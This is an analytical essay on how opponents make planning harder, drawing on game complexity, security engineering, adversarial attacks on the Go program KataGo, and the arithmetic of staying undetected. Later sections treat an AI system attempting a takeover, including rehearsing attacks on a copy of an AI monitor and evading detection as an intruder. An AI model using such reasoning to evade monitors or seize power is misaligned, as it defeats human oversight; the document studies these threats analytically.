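Planning with an incomplete view is easier for a lone planner than for partners. A lone planner can track how likely each possibility is and choose each move when the time comes. Partners can't decide as they go in this way, because how good one partner's move is depends on how the other is responding to things the first can't see.

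The difficulty disappears if the partners can tell each other everything they observe, because their problem then becomes that of a single planner again (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) likewise says that the cooperative problem becomes much simpler if every agent can see the full state of the world. An opponent can therefore make a group's planning much harder without making a move against it, by listening in on its messages so that its members no longer dare to send any. But defenders face the same difficulty when they can't communicate, as when two agencies each hold half of the evidence and aren't allowed to share it.

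Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* (2007) adds rivalry to this problem by putting two teams of such partners against each other. Deciding whether one team has a plan that works against every plan the other might choose is complete for NEXP^NP. This class is like NEXP, except that the computer can also get instant answers to problems in NP.

The extra help is needed to check that the other team has no plan that beats the one chosen. This check is a search for one successful counter-plan in an exponentially large table. If P equalled NP, a computer could do such searches quickly without the help, which would then add nothing. A proof that rivalry makes this problem harder would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. In *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Allen found the same class for two competing teams of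 any size, under one definition of rational competition.

Much of the difficulty comes from letting the partners use memory. Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed that the cooperative problem is just NP-complete when each partner must react only to what it sees at the moment. These partners have far fewer plans to choose from, but the best of those plans may be much worse than one that uses memory.

| Planning problem | Example | Is there an opponent? | Complexity |
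|---|---|---|---|
| One planner, limited length | Peg Solitaire | No | NP-complete |
| One planner against chance, limited length | Games against nature | No | PSPACE-complete |
| One planner, no limit on length | Sokoban | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Two players, limited length | Hex, Othello | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Two players, no limit on length | Chess, checkers | Yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| Partners who see different things and can't talk | Two robots pushing a box | No | NEXP-complete |
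| Two teams of such partners | Rival teams of robots | Yes | NEXP^NP-complete |

Only one proved gap, the one between NP and NEXP, separates puzzles of limited length from anything else in the table. It shows that such puzzles are easier than a problem in which everyone is on the same side.

The table gives only a rough ranking, because the results don't all measure a problem's size the same way. The work on partners and teams assumes a description that lists every possible state. A chessboard can be described briefly, even though the number of possible positions is enormous. As *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* explains, hardness results for games such as Go therefore don't carry over to models that list every state.

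Pure hostility can make a problem easier. Garrido-Merchán notes that a computer can find the best strategies in polynomial time when two players' interests are exactly opposed and the game is small enough to write out as a table of payoffs. If their interests partly overlap, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a fast method. A planner facing a pure enemy only has to prepare for the worst, while one facing somebody who might cooperate also has to think about what that person expects the planner to do. In the takeover example, directors who only wanted to beat the investors would probably be harder to buy off, but they might be easier to plan for than a board where some directors were open to an offer.

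### What the worst case says about real plans

All these results concern exact answers to the hardest cases of problems that can grow without limit. Real planners usually face one problem of a fixed size and will accept a good answer.

Problems that are very hard in theory can be much easier in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. It is as hard as anything in NP, but computers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest.

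Chess programs have become far better than people without being able to work out perfect play. Chess and poker are both too complex for that, so programs search selectively or simplify the game (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014, *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*). Gwern compares Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, with the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings give Komodo an expected score of about 94% in a single game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Programs have also beaten professionals at Go and at poker, where a two-player game can involve more than $10^{161}$ different situations (Yang and Wang, 2020, *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*).

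The worst case still matters when there is an opponent, because the opponent may look for it. Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, takes about 20 million steps to sort a million items in random order, but can take about 500 billion if the order is unlucky. This hardly ever happens with data from nature or ordinary customers. But as Gwern's essay mentions, an attacker who can choose the data can force the slow case and bring down the service that depends on it. Chemists can reasonably plan for typical molecules, but if investors plan for a typical board, the directors may choose a response that the plan doesn't cover.

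The opponent still has to find that response, which can be as hard as any other planning problem. If a plan has one gap in 3.5 billion lines of play, a board of directors with three weeks and legal help may well never find it. Ponsen and colleagues note that even experienced players of complex games often make dominated moves, which another available move would always match or beat. They also distinguish playing not to lose from playing to win, since a strategy that is safe against everybody often misses chances to exploit the actual opponent's mistakes. In their poker experiments, strategies that took some account of the opponent's habits won more from that opponent than the safe strategy did, without becoming very easy for others to exploit.

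A planner therefore needs to cover the replies that its actual opponents might find. These could be anything from a handful of the possible replies to nearly all of them, depending on the opponents' skill, which complexity theory does not measure.

### Only relative skill matters

Some people take computational hardness as a limit on what AI could do to us. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, writes that fears about superintelligence rest on an undefined notion of intelligence, and that complexity is a better basis for thinking about what AI can and can't do. Gwern's essay discusses an earlier argument by the writer Ramez Naam, who observed that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. If so, a far more capable system could solve problems only slightly larger than those people can already solve.

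If a planner looks ahead by trying every sequence of moves, with three options at each move, a thousand times as much computing power lets it look only about six moves further. In a puzzle, that is a small gain, since the planner can solve puzzles only about six moves longer than before.

Gwern replies that small gains can have large consequences, above all in competition. A horse that is faster by a fraction of a second wins the race. In a long enough chess game, a player who sees six moves further than the opponent has a slight edge in choosing each move, which adds up to almost certain victory. Both players are far from perfect play, but neither needs it to win. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who made the same point about P and NP. To defeat humanity, robots wouldn't have to solve every problem in NP quickly. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with rules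 of thumb that are better than ours though still imperfect.

This seems right as an answer to Naam. Complexity limits both sides, so it can't by itself protect the weaker one. The argument also gives no reason to expect an advantage for an AI system that is excellent at research but no better at anticipating its opponents than they are at anticipating it. As AI Impacts argued, little changes if both sides improve together.

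Extra skill is also useless in some contests. In Nim, a player who has a winning position and knows the winning strategy can't lose to anyone. Noughts and crosses ends in a draw between any two careful players, however clever one of them is. Politics and war are presumably far too complex for this, but some narrower contests may be simple enough.

Complexity also does not always burden both sides equally. Someone with the key can unlock an encrypted file in a moment, but if the cipher is good, nobody knows a fast way for a thief to unlock it without the key. The defender chooses the problem that the attacker has to solve, so a thief who is somewhat cleverer than the owner may have no advantage. This is probably the best case for a view like Adams's, because the difficulty protects only the defender.

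Gwern answers that attackers rarely take on the hard mathematical problem. The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, stole encryption keys and tapped private cables. The difficulty of breaking a cipher is often one of the least important factors in a system's security, which is a good reason not to rely on mathematics alone for protection. But intercepting a parcel or stealing a key means acting where people might notice, which a thief could avoid by working on the cipher at home.

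### How far "harder in kind" holds

Some plans need a worst-case guarantee, meaning a level of performance that holds whatever the environment or opponent does. For these plans, opposition very likely makes planning harder in kind than solving a puzzle of the same length. The planner needs an answer to every possible reply, and the number of lines of play to cover grows exponentially with the length of the game.

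But people who seek power hardly ever have such a guarantee, and many have succeeded without one. The comparison with a puzzle is also wrong for most useful work, because research and engineering are full of surprises, and planning for surprises is already in the same class as playing against an opponent. An opponent may look for the gaps in a plan, whereas bad luck exposes them only by accident. This supports the middle claim, because a planner with a given rate of mistakes will do worse against an opponent than against bad luck. How much worse depends on how good the opponent is at finding mistakes.

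The strong claim has less support. Since both problems are PSPACE-complete, a program can quickly translate any Hex position into a problem of planning against chance with the same answer. A system that could solve every problem of planning against chance could therefore play Hex perfectly without learning anything about opponents. No real system can solve all such problems, and the translated ones would look nothing like chemistry, so this doesn't show that skill carries over in practice. But if a system that is good at chemistry turns out to be bad at outmanoeuvring a board of directors, the reason will probably be what it has had the chance to learn.

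## Opponents who adapt and the weaknesses they find

A system can learn to cope with bad luck by experiencing a lot of it. It can't prepare for an opponent in quite the same way, because an opponent who sees it handle one kind of trouble will try another. Security engineers have worked with this difference for decades, and theorists have measured, in a few simple cases, how much worse a system does against an opponent than against bad luck.

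### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrast ordinary engineering, which has to allow for accidents, with engineering against an enemy. They call the first programming Murphy's computer, after the law that anything that can go wrong will. The second, programming Satan's computer, means writing a program for a machine that an opponent controls and whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that this happens "again and again". An attacker who has found a weak point will go back to it, whereas random faults rarely hit the same one twice.

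Anderson and Needham's examples are cryptographic protocols, exchanges of messages by which computers prove who they are. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet nobody noticed a disastrous flaw in one published protocol for 12 years, or in another, which Needham had helped to design, for 17.

The 17-year flaw resembles a trick for playing postal chess against two grandmasters. The trickster plays white against one and black against the other, and passes each one's moves to the other. In the protocol, Bob checks that he is talking to Alice by sending a random number that only she can read and asking for it back. Charlie, who is dishonest, waits until Alice starts a conversation with him, then contacts Bob and claims to be Alice. Bob sends his number. Charlie can't read it, so he forwards it to Alice, who takes it for part of her conversation with Charlie and returns it in a form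 he can read. Charlie passes it to Bob, who then believes that Charlie is Alice. If Bob had included his own name in the message, Alice would have seen that the number didn't come from Charlie.

Random errors would practically never produce this sequence of messages, so the protocol could have run for many more years without anyone noticing the problem.

Other attacks are simpler. A large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the main computers were busy, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, withdrew that person's money with his own PIN, and taught other criminals to do the same. Anderson and Needham report that most security failures in banking and electricity metering came from blunders like this, which people happened to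 find and exploit. The bank eventually adapted too, by checking every withdrawal online, but only after it had lost money.

### Two prices of malice

Suppose a bank keeps copies of its accounts on several computers, which must agree on the order of transactions even if some of them fail. Theorists usually assume partial synchrony, which means that messages may be delayed for an unknown length of time, but the network eventually starts delivering them promptly. Until then, no computer can tell whether a silent one has crashed or is just slow.

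If up to $f$ computers may crash, the others must be able to decide without them. With only $2f$ computers, a network fault could split them into two halves of $f$. Each half would have to proceed as if the other had crashed, and they might reach different decisions. With $2f+1$ computers, every decision needs the agreement of $f+1$, and any two groups of that size share at least one member, which won't agree to two conflicting decisions.

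Now suppose that up to $f$ computers may be traitors, which can tell one group one thing and another group the opposite. A shared member is no longer enough, because it may be a traitor. Out of $n$ computers, a decision can still wait for only $n-f$, since the other $f$ may stay silent. Two groups of $n-f$ share at least $n-2f$ members, and at least one of these must be honest, so

$$n-2f>f,\quad\text{which means}\quad n\geq 3f+1.$$

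A system therefore needs 21 computers to survive ten crashes and 31 to survive ten traitors. Digital signatures don't lower the 31, because a traitor can sign two contradictory messages.

That is a modest requirement, but it assumes the attacker controls at most $f$ computers. Crashes on separate machines are often unrelated, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one machine can use it on every machine that runs the same software. *Schneider on Security* calls it an oversimplification to think that tolerating traitors in this way is enough to resist attacks.

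The difference is sharper when someone sends a message over a noisy line as a string of 0s and 1s, and some of them get flipped. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that if each bit flips by chance, the sender can still communicate almost without error at any flipping rate below one half, by sending a longer string. When chance flips a quarter of the bits, the sender needs at least 5.3 bits for each bit of the message, and when it flips 40%, about 34.

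If an adversary can choose which quarter of the bits to flip, no such fixed ratio is enough for a receiver who must always recover the exact message. Suppose there are 1,000 possible messages, each with its own string. At any one position, the number of pairs that differ is greatest when half the strings have a 0 and half have a 1, which gives 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs out of 499,500, or 50.05%. So two strings differ on average in at most 50.05% of positions, and at least one pair differs in no more than that.

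The adversary can flip half of the positions where the two strings in that pair differ. This requires flipping just over a quarter of the bits, and the result is equally far from both strings, so the receiver can't tell which one the sender sent. With more messages, the share of bits the adversary must flip falls towards a quarter. Random noise may flip just as many bits, but the flips aren't concentrated where they would make the string resemble another message, so a well-designed code almost always leaves the damaged string closest to the original.

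Secrecy can remove this difference. If the sender and receiver share a secret way of shuffling and disguising the bits, the adversary no longer knows which flips would turn one message into another, and might as well choose them at random. The difference also disappears if the receiver will accept a short list of possible messages that includes the right one. So the difficulty an opponent adds depends on what the opponent knows and how certain the planner needs to be.

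### Learning against someone who reacts

A planner who doesn't know the opponent well at the start may learn along the way. Theorists measure how well a learner does by its regret. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner chooses one of several options and sees what it pays. Its regret is how much more it would have earned by choosing the single best option every time:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_t).$$

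Here $a_t$ is the option the learner chose in round $t$, and $r_t(a)$ is the reward from option $a$ in that round. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the learner eventually does about as well as if it had used the best option from the start.

Suppose the options are two slot machines, one paying out 60% of the time and the other 50%. After enough tries, the learner can tell which is better and rarely needs to check the other. With good methods, regret grows like the logarithm of $T$. Now suppose an adversary sets all the payouts in advance, in any pattern, without reacting to what the learner does. The learner has to keep trying both machines in case the worse one improves, and its regret can grow like the square root of $T$. Between 10,000 rounds and a million, the logarithm grows by half, while the square root grows tenfold. Even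 with square-root growth, the average regret per round falls to a tenth of what it was, because there are a hundred times as many rounds.

Even this difference is due less to malice than it seems. If the payouts of two honest machines differ by only one percentage point, a learner can't reliably tell them apart in 10,000 rounds, and it would lose about 100, the square root of 10,000, by choosing the wrong one every time. An adversary who doesn't react to the learner is therefore hardly worse than an unlucky pair of honest machines.

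An adversary who reacts to the learner is much worse. The usual definition of regret doesn't fully capture the damage, because it compares the learner's choices with others it could have made as if the payouts would have stayed the same. Different choices would have changed the opponent's reactions and therefore later payouts. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari therefore define policy regret, which compares the learner's earnings with what it would have earned by choosing the same option in every round, counting the opponent's reactions to that choice. They prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against an adaptive opponent with unlimited memory.

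A learner chooses between two doors in each round of a game. Its opponent knows how it makes decisions, though not how its coin tosses will land, and works out which door the learner is more likely to open first. If the learner opens that door first, both doors give 0 points in every later round, and if it opens the other, both give 1. The learner opens the predicted door at least half the time, so over a thousand rounds its expected score is at most about 500, while always opening the other door would have scored about 1,000. Over a million rounds, the expected shortfall is at least about 500,000, so the expected loss per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

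The learner has no regret by the usual definition. Both doors gave the same reward in every round it played, so switching doors after the first round would have gained it nothing. Similarly, a bidder whose first purchase of shares alerts the board may make every later decision perfectly and still do much worse than if it had begun differently.

The trap depends on the opponent's memory. Arora and colleagues show that if the opponent reacts only to the last few rounds, a learner can keep its policy regret over $T$ rounds from growing faster than $T^{2/3}$. The learner repeats each choice long enough for the opponent to forget earlier ones, and so learns how the opponent responds to that choice. This method works better against a simple automatic filter than against a government that keeps records.

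A trap like this can exist without an enemy. A chemist who uses up the only sample of a rare compound in a badly designed first experiment can't make up for it later, and no method of learning is safe in a world that may contain unknown mistakes of this kind. Opponents differ in having a reason to create such traps and being able to place them where the planner is most likely to go. The theorem is about guarantees, so a planner who knows something about the opponent may still choose the right door.

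### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Regret also gives a reason to expect some systems to be hard to exploit. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if both sides keep their regret low, their average strategies approach minimax strategies, which no opponent can exploit. A program that has played millions of games against itself might therefore have few weaknesses left, at least if its training resembles the theory's ideal.

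*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing itself, and it searches ahead through many possible continuations before each move. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

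Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It began with random play and learned from games against a copy of KataGo that stayed fixed. The adversary had no access to KataGo's internal settings, but it could query KataGo's neural network for the moves it would make in any position. It used this access to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead, whereas a normal Go program predicts that its opponent will play as it would. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

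The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when passing would end the game in a loss under the scoring rules in use. This worked 99.9% of the time, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the trick stopped working.

They repeated the training against the patched program, and a new adversary found a much deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, and 72% against KataGo searching ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. In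 five positions where KataGo still had a chance to avoid losing, the researchers let it search a billion positions, and it chose a losing move every time.

Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. So Go players can't always be ranked in a single order by who beats whom. This circle includes a program stronger than any human, although some theorists had argued that such circles become rarer as players get stronger.

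People can repeat the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

A 2026 match suggests how much the trick helped. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour and extra time, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains. Shin needed those two stones in an ordinary match, while a much weaker player who knew the weakness could give the program nine. The comparison is rough because the programs and settings were different.

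### Defences against new attackers

The obvious defence is to train the program on the kind of position it misplays. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings in them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still using rings but in a slightly different way.

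Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, each time training new adversaries against the finished system. They first tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. A new ring attack beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and in 27% when it searched 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to its training, but another ring attack beat the next version more than half the time.

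The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, a copy of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved copy. The final defender beat all the adversaries it had trained against, usually losing only a few percent of games. But the last adversary, trained against the finished defender, still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. Training that adversary took about a quarter as much computing power as training the defender.

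For the third, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network used in most Go programs with a vision transformer, which can more easily relate distant parts of the board. Convolutional networks work mainly by combining small local patterns, and KataGo's developer had suggested that rings might be hard for a network that evaluates groups locally. The new program reached about the level of top human players, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls "just shy of superhuman". A retrained adversary beat it 78% of the time.

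| System under attack | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before ring training | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo in 2022, before ring training | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
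| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The defences do seem to make attacks harder, since no later attack on KataGo matched the original 97% at 4,096 positions per move. One adversary that began nearly from scratch beat the survivor of the nine-round arms race 81% of the time when the survivor searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

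Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. The defenders' problem was that training against one attack protected them against too few others. Humans see the various ring attacks as small variations on one idea, and beginners can learn to avoid them all, but the programs apparently had to learn each variation almost separately.

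Later work has not clearly solved the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two kinds of network. On 24 games from the original research, the mixed network cut the old adversary's chance of a successful attack from about 70% to 24%. This is encouraging, but the attack was fixed, and other systems had passed such tests only to lose to a retrained adversary. KataGo's main training run began using transformers in August 2026, mainly because they play better for the same computing power. Given how the earlier transformer did, this change probably did not remove the weakness by itself.

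Tseng and colleagues suspect the real cause is self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself has little chance to learn about an attack that neither copy tries. If they are right, training against more varied opponents might help, as might a defender that keeps learning while someone attacks it.

### Practice games and real opponents

The Go results are a reason not to judge a system by its average performance. In *I Am Going To Hit AI With A Hammer*, the blogger kingcnut expects AI systems to become more vulnerable as people rely on them for more decisions, because opponents will deliberately lead them into situations unlike their training. The same could happen to a system attempting a takeover. It might have finished thousands of long projects without trouble and still have a weakness that a much less capable opponent could exploit. Its confidence that it had no such weakness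 would not be reliable evidence.

Strong cooperative performance can also hide such gaps. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a program on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players work together to prepare and serve food. The program scored 240 when it played with a copy of itself. Its score fell to 4.6 when it played with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses, using a method meant to rule out plain sabotage. The program had learned to work well with itself, which is a much narrower skill than working with other players.

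This matters for the worker who gets each of a hundred steps right 99% of the time. The 99% is an average over ordinary situations, and an opponent can change which situations come up. If opponents steer ten of the steps into situations where the worker is right only half the time, the chance of completing all hundred falls from about 37% to about 0.04%. The middle claim could therefore hold even for a system that almost never makes mistakes in its usual work.

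Opponents first have to find those situations, and the attackers in the Go experiments had exceptionally good conditions for finding them. The ring adversary trained on about a million games, which would take some 2,800 years at one game a day. KataGo did not change during that training, the rules were the same every time, and a loss used up only the attacker's computing power. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a weakness, a million attempts will almost certainly reveal it, but a hundred will do so only about 1% of the time.

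Some evidence suggests that weaknesses are hard to find without this kind of practice. Go players used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited its blind spot. When Wang and colleagues tried their adversary on two other strong programs without retraining it, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 432 attackers tested against six defences for AI agents. The strongest attackers against one defence were mostly different from the strongest against another, so an attacker needs to practise on the particular system it will face.

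People resisting a takeover would rarely get a million tries, and they couldn't restart the world after each failure. But only one group has to search for a weakness. Pelrine only had to study the adversary's games, and other people have since used ring attacks against several top programs. Once someone finds a weakness, knowledge of it can spread as quickly as the cash-machine fraud did.

The company that built an AI system might also be able to practise against it. It could run as many copies as it could afford and inspect their internal workings, which is more access than the Go attackers had. But a simulated political crisis resembles a real one much less closely than a practice game of Go resembles a real game. A system may also behave differently in a test than in the world, or keep learning after it has left the company's control. KataGo could lose to the same trick fourteen times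 because it learned nothing between games, whereas a system that remembered its defeats would probably be harder to beat the same way again.

An AI system trying to gain power could practise too. If it had a copy of the software that guards a network, or of an AI monitor that watches for suspicious behaviour, it could attack that copy a million times in private, much as the adversary did with KataGo. It couldn't do the same with a cabinet or an army, whose members argue with each other and change their procedures after a scare. Judging by the results from Go, the advantage goes to whichever side can rehearse against an accurate copy of the other, and an AI system is much more likely to have an accurate copy of its opponents' software than of the people who oppose it.

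## Investigation, retaliation and the decision to try

A planner can rehearse in private for as long as it likes, but it eventually has to act where its opponents might see it. From then on, every step may reveal the plan, and opponents who discover it may retaliate as well as block the next step. Both risks are easy to estimate roughly, and the estimates provide good support for the middle claim.

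### One chance in a hundred

Suppose a plan to take power has 100 steps, and each step carries an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that the plan stays secret to the end is the same as the chance that the worker in the earlier example gets through a hundred steps without a mistake:

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

Compare a useful project of 100 steps, each of which also goes wrong 1% of the time. Here the worker notices a failed step and can try it once more. A step now defeats the worker only if it fails twice, which happens once in 10,000 times, so the chance of finishing the project is

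$$(1-0.01^2)^{100}\approx 0.99.$$

The secret plan and the forgiving project have the same length and the same rate of mistakes, but the gap between their success rates widens as they get longer. At 500 steps, the plan stays secret less than 1% of the time, while the project succeeds 95% of the time. A worker's time horizon can be measured as the number of steps at which its success rate falls to 50%. By that measure, the same worker has a horizon of about 69 steps in the plan and about 6,900 in the project. Assuming that it could manage a secret plan as long as its forgiving projects would overestimate its horizon for secret plans by a factor of a hundred.

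### Rockets are unforgiving too

A rocket with 100 essential parts, each 99% reliable, also reaches orbit only 37% of the time, even though nobody wants it to crash. The calculation depends on having no second chance, so some of the difficulty that people attribute to opponents comes from irreversibility. Some opponents also allow unlimited retries. For example, the program that learned to beat KataGo could lose any number of practice games.

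Opponents take away the usual ways of guarding against failure and recovering from it. Rocket engineers can't take back a launch, but they can test each engine on the ground, fit spares for the parts most likely to fail, and build another rocket. The first three launches of SpaceX's Falcon 1 failed between 2006 and 2008, and the fourth reached orbit. The lessons from each failure still applied to the next launch because gravity had not changed in response. Someone planning to seize power risks discovery with every test that involves other people. Each extra helper might talk, and after a failed attempt the opponents know what to look for.

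So a fair test of the middle claim would compare an adversarial task with a cooperative one that is equally unforgiving of mistakes. A comparison with ordinary laboratory work, which is more forgiving, would attribute too much of the difficulty to opponents.

### When the risks are connected

The figure of 37% also depends on the risks at different steps being independent. Suppose half of all plans meet inattentive opponents, who never notice anything, and the other half meet attentive ones, who have a 2% chance of noticing each step. The average risk per step is still 1%, but a plan stays secret 57% of the time. In the extreme case, one plan in a hundred meets opponents who notice everything, the rest meet opponents who notice nothing, and 99% of plans stay secret. For a given average risk, correlation between steps helps the planner. A takeover attempt would probably involve a good deal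 of correlation, since whether the monitoring works at all affects every step.

Investigators can also connect separate pieces of evidence, which makes long plans harder to keep secret. Suppose no step is suspicious by itself, but each pair of steps carries a 0.02% chance that somebody will connect them and discover the plan. A plan with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs and stays secret 37% of the time, about the same as if each step carried an independent 1% risk of discovery. A plan with 200 steps has 19,900 pairs and stays secret about 2% of the time, compared with 13% under the independent risks.

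A planner may need secrecy for only part of the plan. Investors who want to take over a company, for example, have to keep quiet until they hold enough shares, but publicity may do them little harm after that. If each step has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance of completing the first 20 of 100 steps in secret is 82%, compared with 45% for the first 80. The later steps are still risky, because opponents who know about the plan can resist it openly.

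Nobody has measured the risk of exposure per step for anything like a takeover, and a plan's chance of staying secret depends heavily on that risk. A 100-step plan has about a 90% chance of staying secret if the risk is 0.1% per step, but less than a 1% chance if it is 5%. This arithmetic shows how opposition could make a plan much harder than its length suggests, but not whether it actually does.

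### The defender's dilemma and the intruder's

The saying that a defender must stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once, rests on the same arithmetic. If a company stops 99% of attempts to break into its network, at least one of 100 independent attempts will get through 63% of the time. The security engineer Richard Bejtlich pointed out in 2009 that once an intruder is inside, the defenders need to notice only one sign of its presence. If the intruder must take 100 steps inside the network, each with a 1% chance of alerting somebody, the defenders catch it 63% of the time. An AI agent that starts a rogue deployment inside the company that built it, as considered in METR's Frontier Risk Report, is in this intruder's position from the beginning.

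To succeed, an outsider has to get in and then stay hidden, which happens 23% of the time in this example. If being caught only sends the attacker back to the start, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in five campaigns. If the defenders respond to the first detection by arresting the attacker or shutting it down for good, its chance stays at 23%. The defenders' response to catching an intruder can therefore matter as much as how often they catch one.

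Defenders also have to be looking. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds software update that thousands of organisations had installed. The investigation began when FireEye's staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. That one oddity exposed the whole campaign, which is consistent with Bejtlich's argument. But by then the intruders had been inside some networks for about nine months, and since they had apparently come to spy, they already had much of what they wanted. An intruder who wanted lasting control would have had to stay hidden longer or be ready to fight once discovered.

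### How conspiracies leak

Human plotters can also give each other away. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long large groups can keep a secret. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would have needed too many people to stay quiet for too long. If $N$ people know the secret and each has a probability $p$ of giving it away in any year, by accident or on purpose, the chance that it has come out after $t$ years is

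$$E(t)=1-e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^{N}\right)}.$$

Grimes uses $1-(1-p)^N$, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as the average number of leaks per year. The two are nearly equal for small groups, but for very large ones this substitution understates the risk, because it keeps the average below one leak a year however many people know.

Grimes estimated $p$ from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. For the surveillance programme, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff over six years, which gives about four leaks per million people per year. Tuskegee gives almost the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years,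 gives a rate about 60 times higher.

Grimes deliberately used the lowest figure, which favors the conspirators. Even so, a group that wants to keep the risk of exposure below 5% can have only about 2,500 members if the secret must last five years, 1,257 if it must last ten, and 125 if it must last a century. With the FBI figure, the limit for ten years would be about 21.

The original formula was wrong for groups whose size changes. It multiplied the current rate of leaks by the time elapsed, so the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the conspirators died. In March 2016 Grimes published a *Correction* that adds up the risk over the whole period instead, so the chance of exposure can only rise. The results for groups of constant size did not change. Grimes later used the corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

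Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises more serious problems. All three of Grimes's secrets came out, and nobody can count the secrets that never did. Hagen also takes up the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who revealed these secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, exposed fraud at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret of the usual kind.

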